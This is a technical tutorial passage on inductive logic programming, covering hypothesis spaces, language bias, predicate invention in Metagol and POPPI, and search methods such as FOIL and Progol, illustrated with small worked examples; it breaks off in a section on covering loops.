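# Inductive logic programming: learning symbolic knowledge bases from data, and the limits set by scale and noise

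## Logic programs, knowledge bases and the learning problem

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. The user supplies examples of a relation, together with known facts and rules, and the program searches for new rules that account for the examples. A person can read the learned rules and a reasoning program can run them, so they can go straight into a knowledge base, a stored set of facts and rules from which a program derives further facts. People who combine neural networks with logic are interested in ILP mainly because someone otherwise has to write such rules by hand. ILP also has two long-standing weaknesses, which Rader and Russo (2025), in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, observe in symbolic methods generally: it struggles with noisy real-world data, and the computation it needs often grows exponentially with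 the size of the problem.

### Facts, rules and what follows from them

Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce the subject with four people, two jobs and a liking for lego. Six facts describe them:

```
lego_builder(alice).    estate_agent(claire).    enjoys_lego(alice).
lego_builder(bob).      estate_agent(dave).      enjoys_lego(claire).
```

Each of these is an atom: a predicate, meaning a named property or relation, applied to its arguments. The predicates here take one argument each, while `parent(ann,bob)` takes two. Rules get their generality from variables, which logic programmers write with a capital letter:

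```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule means that anyone who builds lego for a living and enjoys lego is happy. The atom on the left is the head of the rule, and the conditions on the right are its body. Each condition is a literal, which is an atom or a negated atom.

A program derives a new fact by replacing the variable in a rule with a name and checking the body. With alice in place of A, the conditions become `lego_builder(alice)` and `enjoys_lego(alice)`. Both are on the list, so the program adds the head, `happy(alice)`. With bob, the first condition holds, but `enjoys_lego(bob)` is not on the list and no rule yields it, so the program does not add `happy(bob)`. For claire the first condition fails, and for dave both fail. The program now has seven facts instead of six, and applying the rule again adds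 no more.

Logicians define "follows from" without mentioning any procedure. Four predicates and four names give sixteen possible atoms, and an interpretation marks each as true or false. An interpretation is a model of the program if it makes every fact true and never makes the body of a rule true while the head is false. The program entails an atom when that atom is true in every model. It entails `happy(alice)` but not `happy(bob)`, which is true in some models and false in others. For rules without negation there is always a smallest model, and it contains exactly the entailed atoms, here the seven that the derivation reached.

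### Running the inference backwards

Now suppose that nobody knows the rule, but all four people have told us whether they are happy. Alice is and the others are not. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning*, a 2025 paper on reusing learned rules, describes ILP as the opposite of logic programming: the facts come first and the rules that best explain them are the output. The problem has three inputs. The background knowledge B is what the learner has before it starts, here the six facts. The positive examples E⁺ contain `happy(alice)`, and the negative examples E⁻ contain `happy(bob)`, `happy(claire)` and `happy(dave)`. The learner must find a hypothesis H, a set of rules, such that

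$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-$$

where ⊨ means "entails". A hypothesis that meets the first condition is complete, and one that meets the second is consistent. The examples that H entails with the help of B are its coverage. All the hypotheses that the learner may consider make up the hypothesis space, and in this toy case Cropper and Dumančić list six, each a single rule with the head `happy(A)`.

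| Body of the rule | Who comes out happy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `lego_builder(A)` | alice, bob | covers a negative example |
| `estate_agent(A)` | claire, dave | misses alice |
| `enjoys_lego(A)` | alice, claire | covers a negative example |
| `lego_builder(A), estate_agent(A)` | nobody | misses alice |
| `lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)` | alice | complete and consistent |
| `estate_agent(A), enjoys_lego(A)` | claire | misses alice |

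Only one hypothesis survives, partly because the list is short. The fact `happy(alice)` also meets both conditions, but it predicts nothing about anybody else. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, give an example of the opposite problem, a hypothesis that claims too much. An expedition reports a creature with wings and a beak. "It is a bird" explains the report, given that birds have both. "It is a vulture" also explains it, given that vultures are birds, but is a much stronger claim. Logic alone doesn't determine which to choose. Muggleton (1991), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, calls the problem under-constrained and notes that, in the worst case, infinitely many hypotheses fit. Every working system therefore adds a non-logical constraint or preference, such as a language bias (restrictions on which rules it may consider) or a preference for short hypotheses.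 When the examples contain errors, most systems also relax the two conditions and accept a hypothesis that covers many positive examples and few negative ones.

### What a table cannot hold

Nothing so far needs logic. The lego data fit into a table with one row per person and columns for job, liking for lego and happiness, and a decision tree or a neural network could learn from it. The difference appears once the answer depends on how things are connected. In another example from Muggleton and De Raedt, the background knowledge consists of one rule and three facts:

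```
grandfather(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
father(henry,jane).    mother(jane,john).    mother(jane,alice).
```

The positive examples are that henry is the grandfather of john and of alice. The negative examples are that john is not henry's grandfather and alice is not john's. Whether henry is john's grandfather depends on a third person, jane, who has no natural column in a table with one row per pair. The learner proposes `parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y)`. With `mother(jane,john)`, this rule gives `parent(jane,john)`. The background rule combines that with `father(henry,jane)` to give `grandfather(henry,john)`.

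The predicate `parent` does not appear in any example, so the learner has filled a gap in the middle of a chain of reasoning. Its answer is incomplete, since fathers are parents too, but the data did not require a second rule to cover them.

The same difference in size appears with relations over numbers. A single rule can define addition for all natural numbers, but a table covering only the first n of them needs n³ features, as Cropper and Dumančić point out.

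### Closed and open worlds

The program above could not derive that bob enjoys lego. Whether that statement is then treated as false depends on convention. Under the closed-world assumption, anything not known or derivable is false, while under the open-world assumption it may be true or false. The closed-world assumption suits an airline's timetable, where an unlisted flight does not exist. It is a poor fit for a knowledge graph, which is a knowledge base made mainly of two-argument facts that link entities, such as `bornIn(curie,warsaw)`, because a missing birthplace usually means that nobody has entered it.

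The closed-world assumption matters even more for learning, because it can supply the negative examples. According to Muggleton and De Raedt, users in most applications provide only positive examples and let the assumption provide the rest. Suppose that tweety and oliver are birds and that the record shows only tweety flying. The rule `flies(X) :- bird(X)` predicts that oliver flies. Under the closed-world assumption, oliver's absence from the record counts as a negative example, so the learner must reject the rule. In an open world, whether oliver flies is unknown, and the rule is an ordinary generalization of the kind a learner is meant to make.

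The closed-world assumption also determines what negation means. The rule `flies(A) :- bird(A), not penguin(A)` applies to any bird that the program cannot prove is a penguin, so adding a fact about penguins can invalidate an earlier conclusion.

Logic programming languages differ in what they allow. Prolog answers a query by searching backwards from it for a proof. Its lists and other nested terms give it the full power of a programming language, but some queries never finish. Datalog, which developed alongside databases, has no nested terms, and its queries always terminate. In answer set programming (ASP), a solver looks for sets of atoms that satisfy all the rules and constraints, and a program may have one such set, several or none. Rader and Russo see no best choice among the three for work with neural networks, because ASP can express more but the more restricted languages tend to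 run faster.

### Neurosymbolic systems and their knowledge

A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. People also use the term very loosely. The best-known classification has six types, and the first of them, in the summary that Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) give in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, takes in conventional neural networks. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, keep to the stricter sense, which requires logical reasoning over represented knowledge, and propose a common form for such systems. The logic picks out the interpretations that satisfy a formula φ, a neural network assigns each interpretation a weight, and the system adds up the weights of those picked out:

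$$F_\theta(\varphi) = \sum_{\omega} l(\varphi,\omega)\, b_\theta(\varphi,\omega)$$

Here ω runs over the interpretations. In the simplest case l is 1 if φ is true in ω and 0 if not. The belief b comes from a network with parameters θ. (With infinitely many interpretations, an integral replaces the sum.)

Suppose a fifth person, erin, is known only from a photograph, and a network assigns probability 0.9 to erin building lego for a living and 0.8 to erin enjoying it. If the two are independent, the only combination that satisfies the body of the happiness rule has weight 0.9 × 0.8, so the system derives `happy(erin)` with probability 0.72. DeepProbLog, a neurosymbolic extension of Prolog, works this way. As Rader and Russo explain, it trains by computing how the final answer depends on each uncertain fact and passing the correction back to the network. A label such as "happy" can then improve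 the network's recognition of jobs, even without job labels.

The knowledge base supplies reasoning steps that the network does not have to learn, and it turns answers into training signals. Both depend on having correct rules. People write these rules, software extracts them from text or databases, or a program learns them.

Writing rules by hand is slow. Muggleton compared the work that went into expert systems, the rule-based advisers of the 1970s and 1980s. MYCIN, which diagnosed illnesses, had 400 rules that took 100 person-years, or four rules per person per year. XCON, which configured computers, had 8,000 rules that took 180 person-years, plus another 30 every year for upkeep. BMT, which configured fire-protection equipment, had 30,000 rules but needed only two person-years of upkeep a year. Its developers used software that induces decision trees from examples. The tasks were different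 and decision trees are not ILP, so the comparison proves little about ILP, but it shows why learning rules seemed like the solution.

The largest attempt to build a knowledge base without learning was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat launched in 1984 to encode common sense by hand. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, estimates that the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce about 30 million assertions, and judges that it failed. *Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (2020) gives a lower estimate of $120 million, at two to six dollars per axiom. The total cost is high because common sense seems to need so many axioms.

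Hand-written knowledge is also brittle, by which Scaraggi and colleagues mean that it fails when information is incomplete. Without the fact `enjoys_lego(alice)`, the rule in the lego program yields nothing about alice. Under the closed-world assumption, the program then concludes that she is unhappy instead of reporting that information is missing.

Extracting knowledge from text is much faster than writing it by hand, but it mostly yields facts instead of rules. Language models and older text-processing pipelines can produce candidate facts in bulk, but some contain "she" or "it" instead of a name, and others assert a connection that isn't in the text. People therefore usually check them by hand, according to *TripleGrader* (2026), which presents a tool for that purpose. This checking offsets some of the labour saved by extraction.

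Rules can instead be learned from data, but Oneto, Navarin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data* that automatically learned rules can also be brittle or reflect spurious correlations. Learning still takes manual work, because ILP starts from background knowledge that somebody, often a domain expert, has usually written. Cropper and Dumančić acknowledge that critics commonly hold this against the field. If the background knowledge is too sparse, the learner may be unable to construct the right rule. For example, without a predicate for the tail of a list, it cannot assemble the usual program for finding the last element. Adding too much background knowledge, however, enlarges the hypothesis space. ILP users therefore choose what rules can be built from instead of writing the rules themselves, which is often less work, though how much less depends on the problem.

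### Origins, and three claims

Researchers were trying to run deduction backwards before the field had a name. Sammut's *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming* traces the work from Banerji, who used predicate logic to describe concepts in 1964, to Gordon Plotkin around 1970. Theorem provers rely on unification, which finds the most general common instance of two atoms. Plotkin worked out the reverse operation, which finds the most specific atom that has both as instances. For example, from `parent(ann,bob)` and `parent(ann,carol)` it produces `parent(ann,X)`. Plotkin then extended the operation to use background knowledge, and proved that a finite answer may not exist in that case. Ehud Shapiro instead worked from the general to the specific. *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (Shapiro, 1981) presented the Model Inference System, which conjectures Prolog rules and revises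 them when facts refute them. Muggleton's 1991 paper named the field and placed it at the intersection of logic programming and machine learning. The first workshop took place in Portugal the same year, according to *Learning relations and logic programs* (Bergadano and Gunetti, 1994). Muggleton wrote that Plotkin's and Shapiro's systems were both very inefficient and had been demonstrated only on very limited problems. Muggleton's own showpiece, Golem, took under 30 seconds to find a rule relating water levels and flow in a U-shaped tube, from 169 examples and 5,408 background atoms.

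Advocates have since made three main claims for ILP: it needs few examples, its output is readable, and what it learns is easy to reuse. Cropper and Dumančić set out these claims in what they call a simplified comparison with statistical learning.

The first has some striking support. Muggleton and De Raedt report that Golem and a rival system, FOIL, could learn the sorting algorithm quicksort from as few as six or ten examples. They add that this takes much background knowledge. That background included definitions for splitting a list around a value and for joining two lists, which make up most of quicksort, so the number of examples understates how much information the user supplied. The other side of the comparison is also dated. A current language model writes quicksort on request with no examples, though its training data will have contained the program many times.

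The lego rule is easy to read. A rule that Golem learned for ranking drugs, which has eight conditions on chemical structure, is less obviously readable. Researchers have had to run trials with human readers to find out how much such rules help people.

A learned rule is in the same language as the background knowledge, so a system can add it to that knowledge and reuse it. Cropper and Dumančić describe a learner that solved easy text-editing tasks first and then used those programs as parts for harder ones. They also report that irrelevant background knowledge harms learning. A rule that helps with one later task is irrelevant to many others, and a learner that keeps everything it learns has a larger space to search each time.

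## What the rules may say: vocabulary, templates and invented predicates

The lego problem had only six hypotheses because Cropper and Dumančić wrote the list themselves. A learning program has to generate its own candidates, and their number grows very quickly. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2026) count the possible rules for a modest vocabulary of eight relations. Three take one argument (`odd`, `even` and `int`, for integers) and five take two: `head` and `tail` for the first element of a list and the rest of it, `len` for its length, `lt` for "less than" and `succ` for "comes just before". Even if each rule is limited to four literals and four different variables, this vocabulary yields at least 3,183,545 rules. A hypothesis can include or leave out each rule, so there are at least 2^3,183,545 hypotheses, a number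 with 958,343 digits.

The total is so large because conditions combine. With four variables, a one-argument relation can form 4 conditions and a two-argument relation 16, which makes 92 across all the relations, and each condition added to a rule multiplies the number of possible rules. Many of these rules are useless. For example, a rule that requires a number to be both odd and even can never apply. SHRINKER, a program from the same paper, removes such rules before the search starts. The user still sets most of the restrictions on rules, through a language bias.

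A smaller space makes learning more accurate as well as faster. Suppose that the space contains N hypotheses and that the learner returns one that fits all of m randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples then satisfies

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

Blumer and colleagues published a result of this kind in 1987, and Cropper and Dumančić use it to explain why the language bias matters so much. If a hypothesis may contain any number of the rules above, ln N is about 2.2 million, and the formula guarantees nothing with fewer than 2.2 million examples. A learner that prefers short hypotheses does better than this figure suggests, provided a short one fits. If a hypothesis may contain only one rule, ln N is about 15, and 180 examples are enough to keep the error below 10% with 95% confidence. But the smaller space must still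 contain a correct hypothesis.

### Mode declarations

The most popular way to write a language bias is as a set of mode declarations. These state which predicates may appear in a rule, how often, and with what kinds of argument. For a task about lists of letters, a user might write:

```
modeh(1, target(+list,-char)).
modeb(*, head(+list,-char)).
modeb(*, tail(+list,-list)).
modeb(*, empty(+list)).
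```

The `modeh` line describes the head of the rule and the `modeb` lines describe its body. The words `list` and `char` are types. A plus sign marks an input, which must already have a value when the program reaches that condition, and a minus sign marks an output, which the condition supplies. A # sign marks a constant, so `length(+list,#int)` would permit the condition `length(A,3)`.

These four lines permit `target(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B)`, which picks out the second letter of a list. A is the input list, `tail` gives the list C, and `head` gives the letter B. The lines rule out `target(A,B) :- head(A,C), tail(C,B)` because C is a letter and `tail` needs a list. They also rule out `target(A,B) :- empty(A), head(C,B)` because nothing gives C a value. With three variables, types alone reduce the number of possible conditions from 21 to 8 if A and C are lists and B is a letter.

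The number or star at the front is called the recall. A number limits how many times a rule may use the declaration, and a star means no limit. A user can base the number on how many answers a condition could have. A person has at most two parents, so `modeb(2, parent(+person,-person))` is enough, while `grandparent` would have a recall of four.

Progol and Aleph, two long-established learners, need the input and output signs because they write Prolog programs, where the order of the conditions matters. ILASP doesn't use the signs because it writes answer set programs, where the order doesn't matter.

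Small mistakes in these declarations can be costly. Suppose the user gives the output of `tail` the type `char`. No rule can then take the tail of a list and look inside it, so the second-letter rule drops out of the space, along with every other rule that looks past the first letter. An omission can do similar damage. The usual program for the last element of a list has two rules:

```
last(L,X) :- head(L,X), tail(L,T), empty(T).
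last(L,X) :- tail(L,T), last(T,X).
```

The second rule is recursive, meaning that `last` appears in its body as well as its head. If the user declares `last` only for the head, the learner cannot consider this rule. It has to write a separate rule for each list length in the examples, and these rules fail on any longer list.

Users can try to avoid such mistakes by declaring very little, but with a single type, no limits on recall and no distinction between inputs and outputs, the search soon becomes intractable. According to Cropper and Dumančić, users often have to study the task by hand and adjust the declarations by trial and error to get good performance.

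### Templates for whole rules

The other common kind of bias, the metarule, fixes the shape of a rule and leaves the predicates open. The best-known example is the chain:

```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
```

The capitals outside the brackets are placeholders for predicates, and those inside the brackets are ordinary variables. Metagol, a learner whose basic version takes fewer than 100 lines of Prolog, starts from a set of metarules and searches for predicates to put in place of the placeholders. Replacing P with `grandparent` and both Q and R with `parent` gives `grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B)`.

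This is a very strong restriction. With the five two-argument relations counted above, the chain metarule allows only 25 rules for any one target. Metarules also need no types, recall values or input and output signs, so the user doesn't have to know much about the background knowledge.

But the user has to know what shape the answer will take. A learner without a recursive metarule cannot find the second rule for `last`, however many examples it is given. Metagol is also unsuitable for predicates with more than two arguments. In *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, Cropper and Morel (2021) ran Metagol on ten small programming puzzles, mostly about lists. Half of the test examples were positive and half negative, so guessing would score 50%. Metagol scored 50% on seven puzzles and 99% or more on the other three. Their system, POPPI, which uses no metarules, scored at least 98%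 on all ten.

Some of Metagol's failures were timeouts, which reflect its search more than its templates. But on one puzzle, dropping the first k elements of a list, it stopped after 0.2 seconds with a score of 50%. A version of POPPI with the same metarules stopped even sooner and scored the same, which suggests that the templates allowed no correct program. POPPI's own language bias specified types and argument directions and allowed at most two rules, with up to five conditions each. This bias was looser and happened to include correct programs for the puzzles.

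Cropper and Dumančić regard the need for a nearly perfect bias as one of the main problems of the field, and think it is "severely holding back ILP from being widely adopted". They write that Metagol is extremely efficient with suitable metarules but almost useless without them, and that systems that use mode declarations are brittle in the same way.

Researchers have also tried to automate the choice of bias. In 1995, McCreath and Sharma inferred mode declarations from the background knowledge, including types and which arguments should be constants. Picado and colleagues returned to inferring types in 2017. The background facts contain clues to the types. For example, if everything that appears in the second place of `tail` also appears in the first place of `head`, the two places can probably share a type. But Cropper and colleagues point out that mode declarations can't express some useful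 restrictions, such as the fact that no number is both odd and even. Some researchers have looked for universal sets of metarules that would suit any task, but mostly for predicates with two arguments. Cropper and Dumančić still considered the whole area under-researched in 2022. A more recent option is to have a language model write the bias.

*Inductive general game playing* (2019) presents a benchmark of 50 games from a competition for general game-playing programs. A learner must work out the rules of each game from observations of play. The researchers deliberately provided no language bias specific to any game, which left an extremely large hypothesis space for many of them. The ILP systems of the time failed to learn most of the games perfectly.

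### Inventing a predicate

In all these cases the learner works with predicates that somebody has given it. Sometimes the vocabulary lacks a concept that would make the answer much shorter. Suppose a learner has to define `grandparent` and knows only `mother` and `father`. It needs a rule for every combination:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
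grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
```

That makes four rules and 12 literals. If the learner may introduce a predicate of its own, three rules and 7 literals are enough:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- inv(X,Z), inv(Z,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

A reader will recognize `inv` as "parent". Unlike `parent` in the example with henry and jane, this predicate appears nowhere in the input.

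Cropper and Morel call predicate invention useful if it allows a smaller solution, and necessary if the hypothesis space contains no solution without it. In the grandparent task it is useful. If the language bias allowed at most three rules, it would be necessary, because the four-rule program would be excluded. A smaller solution helps because long programs are much harder to find than short ones.

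For a long time few systems could invent predicates. Stefan Kramer explained in 1995 that this is difficult because a learner needs a reason to invent a predicate, and must decide how many arguments it takes and whether it is worth keeping. Some early methods compared existing formulas and made predicates from their similarities or differences. *Theory reconstruction* (2016) notes that such methods tend to produce too many predicates, many of them useless. In another approach, the user declared in advance that a predicate `inv` would relate two people, and the learner only had to define it, which Cropper and Dumančić say "rather defeats the point".

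Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton write in *Turning 30* that interest revived with Metagol because metarules settle several of these questions beforehand. The chain template already gives Q two arguments and determines how they connect to the rest of the rule, so Metagol only has to consider putting a new name in Q's place.

### How Metagol arrives at "parent"

Cropper and Dumančić illustrate Metagol with a small family. Leaving out two facts that play no part, the background knowledge is:

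```
mother(ann,amy).        father(steve,amy).     father(steve,andy).
mother(linda,gavin).    mother(amy,amelia).
father(gavin,amelia).   father(andy,spongebob).
```

The four positive examples are that ann, steve and linda are grandparents of amelia, and that steve is a grandparent of spongebob. The one negative example is that amy is not a grandparent of amelia. Metagol has two metarules, the chain and a copy, `P(A,B) :- Q(A,B)`.

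Metagol learns by trying to prove the positive examples one at a time. When the facts and the rules it has so far are not enough, it fills in a metarule, adds the result to its hypothesis and continues the proof. It limits the hypothesis to one rule at first, then two, then three, and with a limit of n rules it may use up to n − 1 new predicates.

With one rule, Metagol can prove that ann is amelia's grandparent by using `mother` twice in the chain, but it then has no rule left for steve. Two rules are not enough either. With three, it could try writing the combinations out directly, but the four examples need four different ones, so one example always remains unproved. Metagol therefore backtracks, and among the alternatives is a chain with a new predicate, `grandparent_1`, in both open places:

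1. For ann and amelia, it needs `grandparent_1` to lead from ann to somebody, and from that person to amelia. The copy metarule with `mother` gives `grandparent_1(A,B) :- mother(A,B)`, which leads from ann to amy and from amy to amelia. Metagol has now used two rules.
2. For steve and amelia, the rule about mothers does not get it started, since steve is nobody's mother. Metagol uses the copy metarule again, this time with `father`, and reaches its limit of three rules.
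3. The other two positive examples now follow without any new rules. Steve leads to andy and andy to spongebob, while linda leads to gavin and gavin to amelia.
4. Metagol checks the negative example last. Amy leads to amelia, but amelia leads to nobody, so the program does not make amy a grandparent of amelia.

Without a limit on the number of rules, Metagol would have produced only the four direct rules. It invents a predicate meaning "parent" because that is the only way to cover all the examples with three rules.

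In other tasks the templates make invention necessary. Suppose Metagol has only the chain metarule, with `head` and `tail` as background, and has to learn a rule that finds the third element of a list. A chain rule has only two conditions, but the task takes three steps. Metagol therefore invents a predicate that applies `tail` twice, and the main rule applies that predicate and then `head`.

A reader cannot tell what a predicate means from a name like `grandparent_1`. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such names make invented predicates hard to understand and reuse, and proposes using language models to suggest better ones. The problem weakens the claim that learned rules are readable, especially for programs with several invented predicates.

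### Invention on harder tasks

Cropper and Morel measured the benefit on tasks they had designed to favour invention. In one, a robot on a grid has to learn to move right a given number of times, using a single background predicate for one step. Moving 16 times takes a rule of 17 literals without invention. POPPI can do it in 10:

```
f(V,Z) :- inv1(V,W), inv1(W,X), inv1(X,Y), inv1(Y,Z).
inv1(V,Z) :- right(V,W), right(W,X), right(X,Y), right(Y,Z).
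```

Metagol found a program of four rules in which each predicate uses the next one twice, so every additional rule doubles the distance moved. Cropper and Morel compared POPPI with Popper, the system it extends, which could not invent predicates. Under the experiment's limit of five conditions per rule, Popper could not express the longer moves.

The ten programming puzzles tested the opposite case, because they do not need predicate invention. Allowing it hardly affected accuracy but slowed some searches. POPPI took 91 seconds to learn to find a duplicate in a list, compared with 48 for Popper, and 25 seconds to learn to find a list's length, compared with 16 for Popper.

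Invention can also make it possible to express new kinds of rule. A variable that appears only in the body of a rule means "there is some", so a rule can easily require that a structure contain a red cone. Requiring that all its cones be red is harder. Cerna and Cropper (2023), in *Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention*, take this example from Zendo, a game in which players guess a hidden rule about structures built from pieces. Their system, NOPI, learns to say it with a double negative:

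```
f(S) :- scene(S), not inv1(S).
inv1(S) :- cone(S,P), not red(P).
```

The invented predicate means "has a cone that is not red", and the first rule accepts every scene without one. In the corresponding experiment, NOPI scored 100% and Aleph scored 67%. Popper, which could negate the colours but not its invented predicates, scored 55% with four complicated rules about which pieces touch and where they stand. Cerna and Cropper also tested NOPI on 23 tasks, chosen because they should benefit from combining negation with predicate invention. It scored 100% on all but one, where it scored 92%. Its rule for "the largest piece is red" needed two invented predicates and two layers of negation.

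On tasks that did not need negation combined with predicate invention, NOPI did worse than Popper. Cerna and Cropper attribute this to the larger hypothesis space, citing the same result by Blumer and colleagues. They say the main limitation is that NOPI cannot detect in advance whether a problem needs the combination, which leaves that choice to the user too.

An invented predicate is more useful if it helps with later problems. The text-editing learner from the previous section, a version of Metagol, stored both its finished programs and the predicates it had invented for them. On a set of 17 tasks, it solved three that it could not solve when it treated each task separately. Another system, Knorf, rewrites a learner's accumulated knowledge using new predicates that make it shorter overall. Cropper and Dumančić report that Knorf can remove at least half of the literals, and that Metagol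 solved more tasks with the rewritten knowledge.

Board games are a harder test of predicate invention. The competition's rules for *Connect Four* define the players' aim in terms of a line, and define a line in terms of rows, columns and diagonals. The rules could be written without these concepts, but a game's rules can then be several orders of magnitude longer, too long for a learner to find. To arrive at "line", a learner has to invent several different predicates that build on each other, without examples of any of them, whereas "parent" is one step away from the predicates in the input and the robot's moves repeat a single action. In 2022 Cropper and Dumančić judged that methods for inventing predicates were not yet powerful enough to do well on the 50 games.

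## How rules are searched for

A language bias can still leave millions of rules, too many to test one at a time. Learners therefore order rules from general to specific, so that testing one rule gives information about many others. If `happy(A) :- lego_builder(A)` does not cover claire, adding conditions to it will not change that. If it wrongly covers bob, every more general rule does too.

### Which rule is more general

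One program is more general than another if it entails everything that the other entails. Learners rarely check this directly, because no procedure can decide, for every pair of rules, whether one entails the other. They usually compare the text of the rules instead, using θ-subsumption, a test from Plotkin's work.

The test treats a rule as a set of literals. The conditions enter the set negated, because "the head holds if the body holds" means the same as "the head holds or some condition fails". A substitution θ replaces variables with other terms. Rule C subsumes rule D if some substitution turns C into a subset of D:

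$$C\theta \subseteq D$$

Consider these two rules:

```
C:  happy(A) :- enjoys_lego(A).
D:  happy(X) :- lego_builder(X), enjoys_lego(X).
```

Replacing A with X turns C into the set {happy(X), ¬enjoys_lego(X)}. D contains both literals, so C subsumes D and is the more general rule. The test extends to whole programs: P subsumes Q if, for every rule in Q, P has a rule that subsumes it. Dropping a condition from a rule or adding a rule therefore makes a program more general, and the opposite changes make it more specific.

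If C subsumes D, then C also entails D. The reverse does not always hold, and recursive rules show why:

```
C:  last(L,X) :- tail(L,T), last(T,X).
D:  last(L,X) :- tail(L,T), tail(T,U), last(U,X).
```

Applying C twice gives D, so C entails D. But C does not subsume D, because matching the two heads and the condition `tail(L,T)` fixes the substitution, and C's other condition, `last(T,X)`, does not appear in D. Subsumption therefore misses some cases in which one rule is more general than another. A learner that relies on it keeps some rules it could have discarded, but never discards one by mistake.

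### Starting from the examples

Plotkin's operation for generalizing two atoms, introduced earlier, is called least general generalization. Take two facts about the last letter of a list:

```
last([a,n],n).
last([j,o],o).
```

The method compares them position by position. It keeps whatever matches and replaces each pair of differing terms with a variable, using the same variable whenever the same pair recurs. The pair a and j becomes X, and the pair n and o becomes Y both times it appears. The result is `last([X,Y],Y)`, which means that the last element of a two-element list is its second element. If the final position had a new variable instead, the result would be `last([X,Y],Z)`, which means that anything is the last element.

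The method works less well on lists of different lengths. From `last([a,n],n)` and `last([e,v,a],a)`, it produces a statement that anything is the last element of any list with at least two elements. The facts alone are no longer enough to find the pattern, so the learner also needs background knowledge.

Golem, the early learner that found the rule about the U-shaped tube, does this by attaching background facts to each example before comparing them. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate the method with two pictures. One contains a circle and a triangle that points down, and the other contains only a triangle that points down. The method pairs the facts about one picture with the facts about the other, and keeps the pairs that share a predicate. The triangles match, as do their directions and the statements that each picture contains its triangle. The circle has no counterpart. After removing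 a redundant condition, the method gives:

```
bon(X) :- contains(X,Y), triangle(Y), points(Y,down).
```

This kind of search is bottom-up, because it starts with specific examples and generalizes. Cropper and Dumančić say such methods are typically very fast, but tend to produce unnecessarily long hypotheses and are poorly suited to recursion and predicate invention. *Inductive First-Order Formula Synthesis by ASP* (2026), which is about inferring properties that always hold of a system, reports that bottom-up methods scale worse than top-down ones as the number of examples grows. It suggests that each extra example takes about as much computation to process as the one before, but rules out less.

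### One rule at a time

Many established learners use a covering loop. They find one good rule, set aside the positive examples it covers, and repeat until no positive examples are left.

FOIL, which Ross Quinlan published in 1990, builds each rule top-down. It starts with the head alone, which covers everything, and adds one condition at a time, choosing the condition with the highest information gain. Suppose that a rule covers p₀ positive and n₀ negative examples before the addition, and p₁ and n₁ after it. If the condition introduces no new variable, the gain is

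$$p_1\left(\log_2\frac{p_1}{p_1+n_1}-\log_2\frac{p_0}{p_0+n_0}\right)$$

In the lego problem, the empty rule covers one positive example and three negative ones, so the second logarithm is −2. Adding `lego_builder(A)` leaves alice and bob, which makes the first logarithm −1 and the gain 1. Adding `enjoys_lego(A)` leaves alice and claire, so the gain is also 1. Adding `estate_agent(A)` excludes alice, so its gain is 0. If FOIL breaks the tie by choosing `lego_builder(A)`, adding `enjoys_lego(A)` next leaves only alice, which completes the rule.

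Choosing conditions one at a time by their gain works when each condition helps on its own. In the rule for the second letter of a list, `tail(A,C), head(C,B)`, the first condition holds for every list with at least one element. It doesn't separate positive examples from negative ones, so its gain is zero, but `head(C,B)` is no use without it. Cropper and Dumančić describe the same weakness in TILDE, which learns decision trees with relational tests. Such learners can consider several conditions together, but this enlarges the search.

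Progol and Aleph use an example to decide which conditions are worth trying. They pick a positive example and build its bottom clause, the most specific rule in the language bias that explains it. For `last([a,n],n)`, with `head`, `tail` and `empty` as background, the bottom clause is:

```
last(A,B) :- head(A,C), tail(A,D), head(D,B), tail(D,E), empty(E).
```

Here A stands for the list [a,n], B for n, C for a, D for the list [n] and E for the empty list. The body contains everything that the background knowledge can establish about the example. The learner then chooses which of the five conditions to keep, which gives at most 32 rules between this one and the empty rule, all of which cover the example.

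The other examples determine which rule is best. Suppose the positive examples also include `last([j,o],o)` and `last([e,v,a],a)`, and the negative examples are `last([t,o],t)` and `last([e,m,m,a],m)`. By default, Aleph scores a rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative examples it covers.

| Conditions kept | Positive examples covered | Negative examples covered | Score |
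|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| `tail(A,D), head(D,B)` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `tail(A,D), tail(D,E), empty(E)` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `tail(A,D), head(D,B), tail(D,E), empty(E)` | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The learner chooses the last of these rules, which defines the last element of a two-element list as its second element. Plotkin's method reached the same result. The learner adds the rule to its hypothesis, removes the two examples it covers and builds a new bottom clause for `last([e,v,a],a)`. Progol thus builds each bottom clause bottom-up, then searches top-down from the empty rule towards that clause, using an algorithm called A* that explores the most promising rules first.

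### What a covering loop can miss

The best rule at each step does not always belong to the best program. Suppose that six people are happy. Ann, bob and carol are rich, while dan, eve and fay are famous. Bob, carol, dan and eve are also tall, and nobody who is unhappy has any of these three properties. The shortest program has two rules:

```
happy(A) :- rich(A).
happy(A) :- famous(A).
```

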